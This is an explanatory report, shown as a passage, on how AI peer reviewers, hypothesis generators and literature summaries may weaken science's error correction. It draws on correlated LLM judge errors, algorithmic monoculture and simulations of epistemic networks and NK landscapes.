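# How AI referees, hypothesis generators and literature summaries affect science's ability to correct its errors

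## How science corrects its errors, and where AI enters

Scientists publish many claims that later turn out to be false or weak. Error correction is how a scientific community detects such claims and stops relying on them. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. They refereed each other's manuscripts, repeated each other's experiments and wrote surveys to teach newcomers what a field had established. AI systems now do part of it. They write referee reports, suggest hypotheses, and summarize and cite the literature, so their output helps shape what researchers believe. A system that performs one of these tasks well may still make the community worse at finding its mistakes, because correction depends on how the judgments of many people combine.

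### How a community catches a mistake

Most claims are first checked in peer review, before publication. An editor or conference chair sends the manuscript to a few experts, called referees, who judge whether the methods support the conclusions and whether the work is new. Referees mostly work from the manuscript and rarely repeat the study. Other researchers can replicate the study by collecting fresh data, often in a different laboratory and under slightly different conditions, to see whether the result holds. Critics can also publish a rebuttal or a reanalysis of the original data. If a flaw is bad enough, the journal retracts the paper, formally withdrawing it and warning readers not to rely on it.

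In practice, science corrects its errors unevenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025) cites work by John Ioannidis and colleagues on how rarely researchers attempt replications and how contradicted results persist in the literature. It also mentions Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, which stood for twelve years before it was debunked.

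The classic explanation of why science corrects its errors comes from sociology. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, listed "organized skepticism" among the norms of science, which requires researchers to suspend judgment and examine every belief by empirical and logical criteria, whoever holds it. Merton treated this as a duty of the institution as well as a method. In his account, scientists are no more honest than other people, but they behave honestly because fellow experts can check their results, which makes false claims risky. His remark about the "virtual absence of fraud" in science has held up poorly, but his explanation of why scientists behave honestly has held up better. It also implies that the threat of exposure won't deter false claims if hardly anyone checks.

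Checking also corrects errors only if people act on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Helen Longino sets four conditions for effective criticism in a community. The community needs venues for criticism, public standards to which critics can appeal, and a rough equality of intellectual authority, which people can lose by refusing to engage. It also needs uptake, which means that the distribution of beliefs in the community changes over time in response to criticism. If a journal prints every rebuttal but its readers keep citing the original claim, uptake is missing.

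### Why researchers should not all back the same idea

Review, replication and criticism all act on claims that somebody has already made. A community can also go wrong by never pursuing the better idea, and it can protect against that by spreading effort over rival approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed that sensible individuals may fail to do this. The paper's opening example is the phlogiston theory, which explained burning by the release of a supposed substance and which nearly every chemist in Europe accepted in 1774. If one experiment in 1787 had moved the support for it from 0.51 to 0.49, every rational chemist would have switched sides at once. Each would have followed the evidence, but both before and after the experiment the whole community would have been working on just one of two almost equally supported theories. Geology faced a real risk of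 this kind with continental drift. The geophysical arguments against it looked overwhelming in the 1920s and 1930s, and it was lucky for geology that Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on it.

Kitcher's simplest model has N chemists looking for the structure of a molecule by either of two methods. With n people on a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance it would have with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Assume that the two methods cannot both succeed. The community's chance is then highest when the next worker would add equally much to either method, which happens when the number of people on the more promising method is

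$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

For example, with 100 chemists, k = 0.1, and ceilings of 0.5 and 0.3 for the two methods, the best split is about 53 to 47, which gives the community a 79 percent chance of finding the structure. If every chemist picks the better method, the chance is 50 percent.

The desire for personal recognition can correct this. Suppose the chemists want only to win a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As a method becomes crowded, each person's chance of winning falls, so some people switch to the other method. With the same numbers, the split settles at 63 to 37, and the community's chance of success is again about 79 percent. But Kitcher also found that when a method yields little until a critical mass of people works on it, one person gains nothing by switching to it alone, and a large community can get stuck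 with everybody on one method.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied similar reasoning to an actual institution, the rule that all the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that the rule allocates effort efficiently where a second success adds little benefit to society, as is typical in science. This argument faces two good objections. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg replied that real scientists know too little about what their colleagues are doing to make the calculations that Kitcher and Strevens attribute to them. And Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, pointed out that a reward for being first discourages replication. The efficiency argument assumes that the first result is sound, which is what a replication would test. So the incentive that spreads scientists over rival ideas also discourages one of the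 ways they could find out which idea is right.

### Responsiveness to evidence

Together, these processes should make a scientific community responsive to evidence. Responsiveness is the degree to which the community's accepted view would change if the evidence were different.

Suppose a field correctly believes that a drug lowers blood pressure, but only because an early positive paper was widely cited and hardly anyone read the later trials. The field would believe the same thing if those trials had shown no effect, so its belief is true but unresponsive to evidence. One simple measure of responsiveness is the probability that the field accepts the drug when the trials favor it, minus the probability that it accepts the drug when they do not. The score is 1 if the field always follows the trials and 0 if the trials make no difference.

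The full test would require rerunning a field's history with different data, which nobody can do. Researchers can run smaller versions, such as a planted-flaw test, in which they put a known error into a manuscript and see whether the referees' verdict changes.

Longino's uptake condition is close to this idea, but it covers only criticism that somebody has voiced. If every critic overlooks the same flaw, a community can take up all the criticism it receives and still be unresponsive to the evidence. Responsiveness is also different from speed. Kitcher's chemists, who all change sides at 0.51, respond instantly to the evidence they have but give up the chance to collect more.

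In AI research, "alignment" usually means that a single system pursues the aims its developers or users intend. The word can also apply to an institution. A conference, a journal or a whole field is aligned with the aim of responsiveness if its rules, rewards and tools together produce a consensus that passes the counterfactual test. This depends on more than the quality of the individual parts. Merton's scientists are ordinary people who stay honest because others scrutinize their work, and Kitcher's prize hunters divide their labor well for selfish reasons. Conversely, a careful, accurate AI referee might do harm if every journal used it and nobody else looked for the flaws it misses. Evaluating an AI system therefore requires both testing it alone and comparing the community that uses it with the same community without it.

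### How well people do it

Peer review is noisy even without AI. The best-known measurement of this noise comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in machine learning, a field where conference papers carry the weight that journal articles carry elsewhere. In 2021 the conference's organizers sent a random 10 percent of submissions through review twice (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*). Each copy of a paper had its own referees, its own area chair (who weighs the reports and recommends a decision) and its own senior area chair. The committees did not know about the experiment, but the authors did and had to answer both sets of reviews.

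Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reports went out, 203, or 23.0 percent, were accepted by one committee and rejected by the other. Because most papers are rejected, two committees would often agree even by chance. The committees accepted 22.7 percent of papers on average, and two committees choosing by lottery at that rate would disagree on 35.1 percent. Real review thus removed about a third of the disagreement that pure chance would produce. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 percent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), the fuller paper on the experiment, likewise reports that about half of the accepted list would change if the process ran again.

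Being more selective would not have made the committees agree more. The two committees marked 29 and 25 papers for the conference's more prestigious slots, talks and "spotlights", and agreed on three. The conference's growth does not seem to explain the disagreement. In a smaller run of the same experiment in 2014, when the conference received less than a fifth as many submissions, the committees disagreed on 25.9 percent of 166 papers.

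To find out how much of this disagreement was error, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of the disputed papers to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48 percent of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. The chair stood by the original decision in 45 percent and conceded that the other committee was right in only 7 percent. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably healthy, since experts can share values and weigh them differently. But in some cases one committee missed an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close prior work that the other had found, and those are failures of error detection. A flaw in the design may have skewed the numbers a little. For 50 papers, the submitting authors replied only to the more favorable set of reviews, and the duplicated papers did slightly worse than the rest of the conference.

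The experiment measures consistency but cannot measure accuracy, because nobody knows which papers deserved to get in. A conference that used one AI system with fixed settings to review every paper could therefore get a perfect score for consistency while accepting the wrong papers every time.

Replication studies provide a baseline for how often published findings hold up. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. For 151 of the claims, or 55.1 percent, the new data gave a statistically significant result in the original pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Two earlier projects had lower success rates. The New York Times (2026) reports that replications matched the original results for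 39 percent of 100 psychology papers, and that fewer than half of 50 experiments in cancer biology held up.

The 55 percent figure depends on how success is measured. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent across thirteen criteria. López-Nicolás (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Evaluation of replication success* and concluded that one original study and one replication often hold too little information to settle whether a finding is real. The other 45 percent of claims are therefore not necessarily false, and correction by replication is slow even when researchers carry out the replications.

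### Where AI enters

The AI systems discussed in this report are mostly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on a very large amount of text. During training, an LLM repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Further training on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers teaches the model to follow instructions, including requests to summarize or judge a paper. Everyone who uses the same version of a model uses the same weights. Its answers vary because it picks words with a little randomness, but this randomness cannot add knowledge that the weights lack.

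When many people rely on a few models, they may share errors. Human referees have read different things and learned from different teachers, so they tend to make mistakes on different papers. If each of three referees misses a certain kind of flaw three times in ten, independently of the others, all three miss it less than 3 percent of the time. But if three copies of one model all miss the flaw in the same papers, they catch it no more often than one copy would. Switching to another company's model helps only partly, because developers train on much of the same public text with similar methods.

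*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this in reviews. It compared AI and human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and with human scores at only 0.15. The AI reviews were also worded more alike than the human reviews, so a second AI review probably adds less than a second human one. These results don't show how many mistakes the models share, because good judges also agree with each other. Noise in the human scores would also by itself lower the correlation between AI and human scores.

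AI enters science's corrective processes at three points, one of which is pre-publication review. Its use there is already common. Baumann and colleagues cite a detection study that labeled 21 percent of the ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated. The possible gain is large because human committees often overlook errors, but the risk is that reviews everywhere will now miss the same ones.

AI also affects what happens after publication, by summarizing literature and suggesting what to cite. A failed replication, rebuttal or retraction corrects nothing until the people who rely on the original claim hear about it. If researchers learn about a field through an AI summary, uptake in Longino's sense depends on whether the summary mentions the criticism.

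Finally, AI hypothesis generators can affect how researchers divide their effort. A model might widen the search by proposing a route nobody had considered. But suppose Kitcher's 100 chemists all ask the same assistant which method to try. It can correctly recommend the more promising method to each of them, but if they all follow that advice, the community's chance of finding the structure falls from 79 percent to 50 percent.

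## Models of shared advice and loss of diversity

Three referees who err independently and three copies of one model are opposite extremes. Most real groups of judges fall between them, and a short formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of where.

### How many judges a group is worth

Suppose that n judges score a paper, and that each score is the paper's true quality plus an error. Let every error have the same variance σ², and let the errors of any two judges have correlation r across papers. If r is 0, one judge's mistake gives no hint of another's. If r is 1, they always err together. An editor who averages the scores gets a result whose error has variance

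$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

The first term in the numerator comes from the n separate errors and the second from the n(n − 1) pairings of one judge with another. If the judges were independent, m of them would leave a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

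At r = 0.5, three judges count as 1.5 independent judges, and ten count as 1.8. The formula approaches 1/r as n grows, so at this correlation no number of judges can count as more than 2. At r = 0.1, three judges count as 2.5. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for dependent sources of information in general.

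Agreement between AI reviewers' scores cannot serve as r, since accurate judges also agree with each other. Estimating r requires knowing the right answer for a sample of cases, which peer review rarely supplies. The formula also misses any error that is the same on every paper. For example, r does not change if all the judges score every paper one point too high.

Researchers have therefore measured r on tasks with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLMs from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number only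 to about 2.6. All nine were right on 29 percent of the questions and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 questions. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges, though this comparison somewhat favors the humans because human votes defined the correct answers. On ambiguous questions, some of the models' shared "errors" may just be readings that most people don't share.

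A panel's accuracy depends on how good its judges are as well as how independent they are, so a panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked LLM judges which of two answers was better, using 400 pairs with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so they counted as only 1.41 judges. Their majority vote was still right on 93 percent of the pairs. A panel of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, counted as 3.75 judges but was right on only 60 percent, with ties counted as wrong.

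The high correlation among strong models seems to extend beyond one test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three LLMs had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event pushes everyone's errors in the same direction. Even so, the pattern suggests that a journal that uses the three best models as referees will get fewer mistakes, but the models are unlikely to catch each other's remaining ones. Mixing different kinds of judges may help more. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, pairs of one frontier model and one small open model had errors that correlated at only 0.07.

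### When everybody adopts the better tool

When a journal or funder uses the same tool as everyone else, it is often because the tool is better than what it had before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this sensible choice can leave everybody worse off. In the paper's model, two firms hire from one pool of candidates. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest available candidate on its imperfect ranking. A firm can make its own ranking or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

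The same thing can happen to two funders choosing among three proposals, one of which would lead to a breakthrough. Suppose each funder has its own panel, which independently ranks the breakthrough first half of the time, second a quarter of the time and last a quarter of the time. The funder that chooses first picks the breakthrough with probability 0.5. If it picks a dud instead, the second funder picks the breakthrough with probability 0.625, because its panel may have ranked the breakthrough first or just behind the dud that the first funder took. The probability that one of them backs the breakthrough is therefore about 0.81.

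Suppose an AI tool ranks the breakthrough first 55 percent of the time, second 25 percent and last 20 percent, which is better than either panel does. But if both funders use it, they fund the top two proposals on a single list, and the chance that one of them funds the breakthrough drops to 80 percent. Neither funder has a reason to go back to its own panel, since its own chance of funding the breakthrough would then fall from 40 to 39 percent.

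Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if two conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this trap. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up on that list, so the firm that chooses second benefits from an independent ranking. The second is that this firm does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. The loss can occur even when the algorithm is working properly under ordinary conditions.

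The theorem is a warning about modest improvements, and a large enough improvement still outweighs the loss of diversity. If the tool in the example put the breakthrough last only 15 percent of the time, the funders' joint chance would rise to 85 percent. The losses may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

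### How fast agreement can lock in a mistake

The firms in that model choose once, but scientists keep collecting evidence, and what they collect depends on what they already believe. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) begins with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with a well-understood old one. They give the new treatment a 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 chance of being better. The two optimists try it, and the other two stay with the old treatment. The new treatment is in fact better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it, each with a result 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better. All four researchers hear about both trials and update correctly, so their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now nobody thinks the new treatment is the better bet, so nobody tries it again and no further evidence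 about it arrives. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only about her own trial, her probability would have fallen only to 0.56, and she would have run another one.

Zollman's full model repeats this over many rounds. It is a "bandit" model, named after slot machines, in which a player learns about a machine's payout only by playing it. The old treatment has a known success rate. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and each researcher holds a probability that it is better. In every round:

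1. Researchers whose probability is above one half try the new treatment on a batch of patients. The rest use the old one, which teaches them nothing new.
2. Each researcher sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
3. Each researcher updates her probability by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

A run ends when everybody has given up on the new treatment, or when everybody is more than 99.99 percent sure that it is better.

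Zollman set the new treatment to be better and ran the model 10,000 times for each of several networks. Researchers in a ring, who each heard from just two neighbors, found the truth most often. A complete network, in which everyone heard from everyone, was the fastest to succeed but failed most often. An unlucky batch of results reaches everyone in a complete network and can discourage them all at once, whereas in a ring it discourages a few people while others continue testing. Among six-person networks with only one person still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable one to have nobody using it a round later.

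An AI assistant that promptly told every researcher about every result would push a field towards the complete network. The field might then abandon a good idea too early even if all the assistant's summaries were accurate, as all the reports in Zollman's model are.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that sparse networks have an advantage in only a small part of that range. Zollman had set the treatments' success rates at 50 and 50.1 percent, which are extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage shrinks to less than two percentage points when the better treatment succeeds 51 percent of the time, and it disappears at 52.5 percent. Most of the advantage also disappears in larger communities. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original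 success rates, the complete network got the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring in 100 percent, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20.

This reply narrows the conditions under which Zollman's result holds. Isolation never reduced accuracy in these simulations, and it improved accuracy when there were few researchers, small samples and small differences between the rival options. The small effects in the large replication project in the social and behavioral sciences suggest that some sciences work under those conditions.

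But even in hard cases, keeping scientists ignorant of each other's results seems like a poor remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that researchers could safely share everything if some of them were stubborn or exploratory enough to keep testing the less popular option, or if the field demanded more data before dropping a theory. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) counts lower connectivity as only one of five ways to avoid premature agreement. These methods all help by maintaining transient diversity, meaning that the rival options survive long enough for a proper test. The diversity has to be transient because the mechanisms that maintain it can also do harm by delaying consensus on a successful theory (Wu and O'Connor, 2022, *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*).

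### Monocultures of knowing

The researchers in Zollman's model know that there are two treatments. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Lisa Messeri and MJ Crockett raised the possibility that AI tools could hide some options altogether. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) summarizes their argument, which distinguishes a monoculture of knowers, in which scientists have similar standpoints, from a monoculture of knowing, in which they all do science in similar ways. AI tools might produce the second by favoring quantitative methods that look portable and scalable but leave out context and local detail.

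The people who build a research tool decide how to turn a question into something measurable, which sources to consult and how to rank the results. Researchers who use the tool adopt those decisions too, often without knowing that anyone made them. If many teams do this, they can fall into what Messeri and Crockett call an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which they believe they are searching the full range of hypotheses but are searching only the part that the tool handles well. This can happen even if nobody defers to the AI on any particular question, because the tool can narrow the options before a researcher starts choosing.

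This conceptual argument describes a mechanism but does not measure it. Bibliometric data would be needed to show whether research topics have narrowed. The argument also does not establish when narrowing would be harmful, and scientists often converge on a method because it works.

### A simulation of three kinds of AI advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tried to find out when convergence does damage. They used an NK landscape, a model from theoretical biology that many researchers have borrowed to study collective problem-solving. A research strategy is a list of N yes-or-no decisions. For a team developing a drug, one decision might be whether to use a certain machine-learning method to screen molecules, and another might be how to recruit patients. The value of a strategy d is the average payoff of its decisions:

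$$f(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i\big(d_i;\, S(d_i)\big)$$

Here S(dᵢ) is the set of K other decisions that affect the value of decision i, and φᵢ gives that value for each combination. If K is 0, a team can settle each decision separately. As K rises, a change that helps one team may hurt another, and the landscape has more local optima, which are strategies that no single change can improve even though much better ones exist. The main simulations used K = 9 and N = 20, which allows about a million strategies.

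AI tools can advise on only ten of the twenty decisions, the "computational" ones. So it matters how far those ten depend on the other ten, and the simulation measures this by modularity:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum k_{\text{in}}}{\sum k_{\text{in}} + \sum k_{\text{out}}}$$

For each decision, k_in counts the influences on its payoff from its own half of the problem, including the decision itself, and k_out counts those from the other half. With K = 9, these total ten. At ρ = 1, all ten come from the decision's own half, so a team could solve the two halves separately. At ρ = 0.6, an average of four come from the other half.

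A community has 100 teams. Each starts with a random strategy and has the expertise to change only some decisions, usually ten. In each round, a team has a small chance (10 percent in the main runs) of looking at its most successful neighbor's strategy and copying it if it is better. Otherwise, the team either asks the AI or tries changing one decision within its expertise, and it keeps the change only if the strategy improves. Each of these actions uses up the team's round, whether or not it helps.

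The researchers compared three kinds of advice. Uniform advice gives every team the computational half of the strategy used by the community's best team. Randomized advice draws on a random team from the top tenth. Personalized advice identifies the single computational decision a team should change, given its other choices.

Uniform advice helped when the problem was highly modular (ρ of 0.8 or more), especially if teams asked for it at low to moderate rates. At 0.7 or below, it made little difference at best and did harm when teams used it heavily. It reduced diversity in every case, by 25 percent on average. Diversity was the average number of decisions on which two teams differed, summed over the whole run, so it reflects both how much the teams differed and for how long.

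The loss of diversity was often harmless. Diversity fell substantially in highly modular problems, but uniform advice also produced better final strategies there. The best computational setup in such a problem works well for every team, so the teams that gave up their own setups lost little of value. In less modular problems, diversity fell by less, but the results stagnated or got worse. We therefore learn little from a drop in diversity unless we also know how the quality of the work changed.

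Uniform advice can do harm in two ways. First, everybody copies the current leader, much as in Zollman's complete network. Performance jumps, but the community settles near the leader's strategy before anybody has found a better one. Second, when the leader's computational choices depend on its other choices, they don't suit most teams, which reject the advice and lose a round they could have spent exploring. With less exploration, their neighbors also have fewer good strategies to copy.

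Together, these effects explain why early gains can turn into later losses. In the first tenth of the rounds, uniform advice brought substantial gains whether teams could change five or fifteen decisions by themselves. By the end, communities of narrow specialists kept a small benefit because the advice filled gaps in their expertise. Broadly skilled communities would have found good strategies anyway, and they often finished behind similar communities without AI. The tool would have looked beneficial for both kinds of community in an evaluation that stopped after the first few rounds.

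Randomizing the advice solved only the first problem. In fully modular problems, randomized advice kept the benefits even at high rates of use and slightly outperformed personalized advice. In less modular problems, it failed much as uniform advice did, because the choices of a randomly selected good team suit other teams no better than the leader's choices do.

Personalized advice improved results across all levels of modularity and, at low rates of use, preserved or slightly increased diversity. It helped least in fully modular problems, partly because always taking the best next step leads teams to nearby local optima. A version that could recommend two changes at once did better. Communities also did better when their own expertise lay mostly in the ten decisions the AI could not advise on, which suggests that people gain most from such a tool when they work on what it can't do.

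The case for personalization is weaker than these results suggest. The uniform system uses only information about which team is currently doing best, while the personalized system uses the true payoff of changes nobody has tried, which no real assistant would have. In a further test, Fazelpour and colleagues had the AI copy the computational half of an existing team's strategy, as uniform advice does, but choose the team whose half would suit the asker best. This approach also did much better than uniform advice, which supports their view that context matters. But the AI again had access to the true payoff of untried combinations, so the test doesn't fully separate the benefit of tailoring from the benefit of that information. A version of the personalized system that sometimes made mistakes performed slightly worse, but the overall pattern was the same.

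The teams are also idealized. They can instantly tell whether a recommendation works, so bad advice wastes one round. A real group might spend years on a bad method and publish results it later has to retract. The teams also have no beliefs, so personalized advice cannot flatter them or confirm their prejudices. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge both limits and warn against reading their results as an endorsement of personalization.

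### Models that learn from each other's text

In all of these models, the source of advice stays equally good or improves as the community does. But real LLMs learn from text, and a growing share of that text comes from other LLMs. When an LLM trains repeatedly on its own output, its mistakes accumulate and rare material disappears, an effect called model collapse. A related worry, known as knowledge collapse, is that a society relying on such LLMs will drift towards a narrow and perhaps inaccurate set of ideas.

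Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several different models slows the decline. They gave a fixed amount of Wikipedia text to one small language model, or divided it equally among 2, 4 or 16 copies. Each model trained on its share and then wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled the output, then divided it among the models for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, they measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) on a fixed set of genuine Wikipedia passages.

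The single model did best at first, because it had seen all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models gave the best result, and the best number of models increased with the number of rounds. Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output, but can still learn from text by a model with a different background. When the models were almost three times as large, the single model collapsed faster, and 16 models gave the best result over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with genuine text in every round improved the results, especially for the single model, but several models still did better than one in the long run.

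The experiment is good evidence that a single source can look better in the short run and do worse in the long run, but it is weaker evidence about science. The models had 125 to 350 million parameters, far fewer than current systems, and at least nine tenths of their later training text was model-generated. Commercial developers can filter their data and continue adding human writing. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia's wording, so a model could score well while repeating Wikipedia's mistakes. The experiment involved no people, so it tested model collapse and is only indirect evidence about knowledge collapse.

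### Agents that hold two theories at once

In Fazelpour's model, teams hold one strategy at a time, and in Zollman's, researchers compare two treatments that differ only in their success rates. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, argue that such agents are too simple to represent a change of theory. They draw on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who held that the failures of an accepted theory often become visible only when someone compares it with a rival. Their "pluralist" agents hold two complete theories, keep a set of estimates of what each one predicts, and separately track how strongly they favor one theory over the other. "Monist" agents have only one set of estimates.

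The example is again combustion, with the phlogiston theory competing against the oxygen theory. Both theories describe how far something burns, how much gas it takes up and how its mass changes. They disagree about mass, which should fall if burning releases phlogiston and rise if it adds oxygen. In one simulation, the oxygen theory was correct, and eight agents observed only gas uptake while eight others observed only mass. When the pluralist agents shared just their predictions under each theory, the gas observers came to favor phlogiston and the mass observers came to favor oxygen, even though the two groups were in contact throughout. When they also shared which theory they favored, both groups settled on oxygen.

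Another simulation began with 24 agents who had good evidence for the phlogiston theory. The evidence then changed to favor the oxygen theory, but only four agents could see the change clearly. The other twenty became nearly certain of the oxygen theory within the 600 rounds only if agents shared how strongly they favored each theory. When agents shared only their predictions, the twenty made slightly better forecasts but moved towards the oxygen theory more slowly than when agents did not communicate.

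These results suggest that an AI summary of a literature could accurately describe what each of two theories predicts, but leave out which one the evidence favors, and its readers might then keep the wrong theory. But verdicts can also spread errors. The four well-informed agents happened to be right, and agents pool their support by the same rule whether a verdict is correct or mistaken. An AI system that told everyone which theory was winning would bring back the danger in Zollman's complete network.

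The comparison with monists is less informative than it sounds, because monists cannot represent a switch between theories and so could never have made one. Hallgren and colleagues also say their results do not establish that pluralism improves discovery. Both theories stay available throughout, and the agents never choose which experiment to run, so neither theory can be abandoned too early.

### What simulations like these can establish

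Rosenstock and colleagues distinguish two uses of a model. A "how-possibly" model refutes the claim that something cannot happen, which takes only one case. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem does this for the claim that a more accurate shared tool cannot make decisions worse overall. A "how-potentially" model describes something that might be happening in real communities. It is worth taking seriously if the effect survives changes to the model or if there is good reason to think its conditions hold in the world. Zollman's result about sparse networks does not survive such changes well. The need for transient diversity is more robust, since it held in every model that Rosenstock and colleagues discussed.

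Some of the quantities in these models are much easier to measure than others. A conference could estimate the correlation between its AI reviewers' errors by planting flaws in papers and recording which reviewers miss which flaws. Modularity is harder to measure. Fazelpour and colleagues argue that fields create it through standards, protocols and the division of labor, and that it is rarely a fixed property of a scientific problem. The same AI tool might therefore help one field and harm another that studies a similar problem but organizes its work differently.

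## Models of what faster work does to authors and reviewers

AI tools make research faster, which affects two decisions that error correction depends on: whether a paper is good enough to send to a selective journal, and how much to check it before calling it finished.

### The submission loop

Most authors don't send every paper to the most prestigious journal in their field, because a likely rejection would waste months. They do part of the referees' job by holding back weaker work. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025), published in *PLOS Biology* in February 2026, models this screening by adapting Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani's model of grant competitions.

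In the model, an elite journal has room for a fraction k of a community's papers, and a mega-journal publishes everything else.

1. Each paper has a true quality θ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. The author cannot see θ but has a private signal of it, X, which equals θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ_X.
3. The author decides whether to submit. Submitting costs c, which includes the delay in publishing if the elite journal says no. Getting in is worth v.
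4. Referees give the paper a score Y, which equals θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ_Y, the review noise. The journal accepts every paper that scores above a cutoff.

Rank the authors by their private signals, from q = 0 for the least confident to q = 1 for the most confident, and let a(q) be an author's chance of acceptance. Two conditions then determine who submits and where the journal sets its cutoff:

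$$v\,a(\hat q) = c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_{\hat q}^{1} a(q)\,dq = k$$

Under the first condition, the marginal author q̂, the least confident one to submit, breaks even. Under the second, the journal fills its pages.

Suppose the journal has room for 20 percent of papers. If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, the marginal author has a 20 percent chance of acceptance. If it is worth ten times the cost, authors will submit with a lower chance of acceptance, and the marginal author's chance is 10 percent. Solving the two conditions with σ_X = 1 gives the results below. The last column is the average quality of the published papers as a share of what perfect selection would achieve, so choosing at random from all papers would score zero.

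| Value of publication ÷ cost of submitting | Review noise σ_Y | Authors who submit | Quality of published papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 55% | 76% |
| 10 | 1 | 74% | 73% |
| 5 | 2 | 66% | 56% |
| 10 | rises with submissions | 77% | 70% |

Doubling the relative value of publication gives referees a third more work but hardly changes what readers get. Doubling the noise in review scores adds less work but damages the journal much more. It also attracts submissions, because mediocre papers have a better chance when scores are less accurate.

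The loop arises if extra submissions also make reviews noisier. This is plausible because an editor with more papers must either ask the best referees to do more or recruit worse ones. When reviews are noisier, more authors submit in the hope of a lucky acceptance, which adds to the load again. The table's last row uses a rule from one of Bergstrom and Gross's numerical examples, σ_Y = 0.25 + √L, where L is the share of authors who submit. Under that rule, the loop adds only about three percentage points to the rise in submissions. A steeper rule would add more, and in principle the loop could continue until everybody submitted everything, but Bergstrom and Gross think this unlikely under reasonable settings.

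The journal can never receive more than v/c papers per available slot, however bad its reviews become, because nobody submits a paper with a chance of acceptance below c/v.

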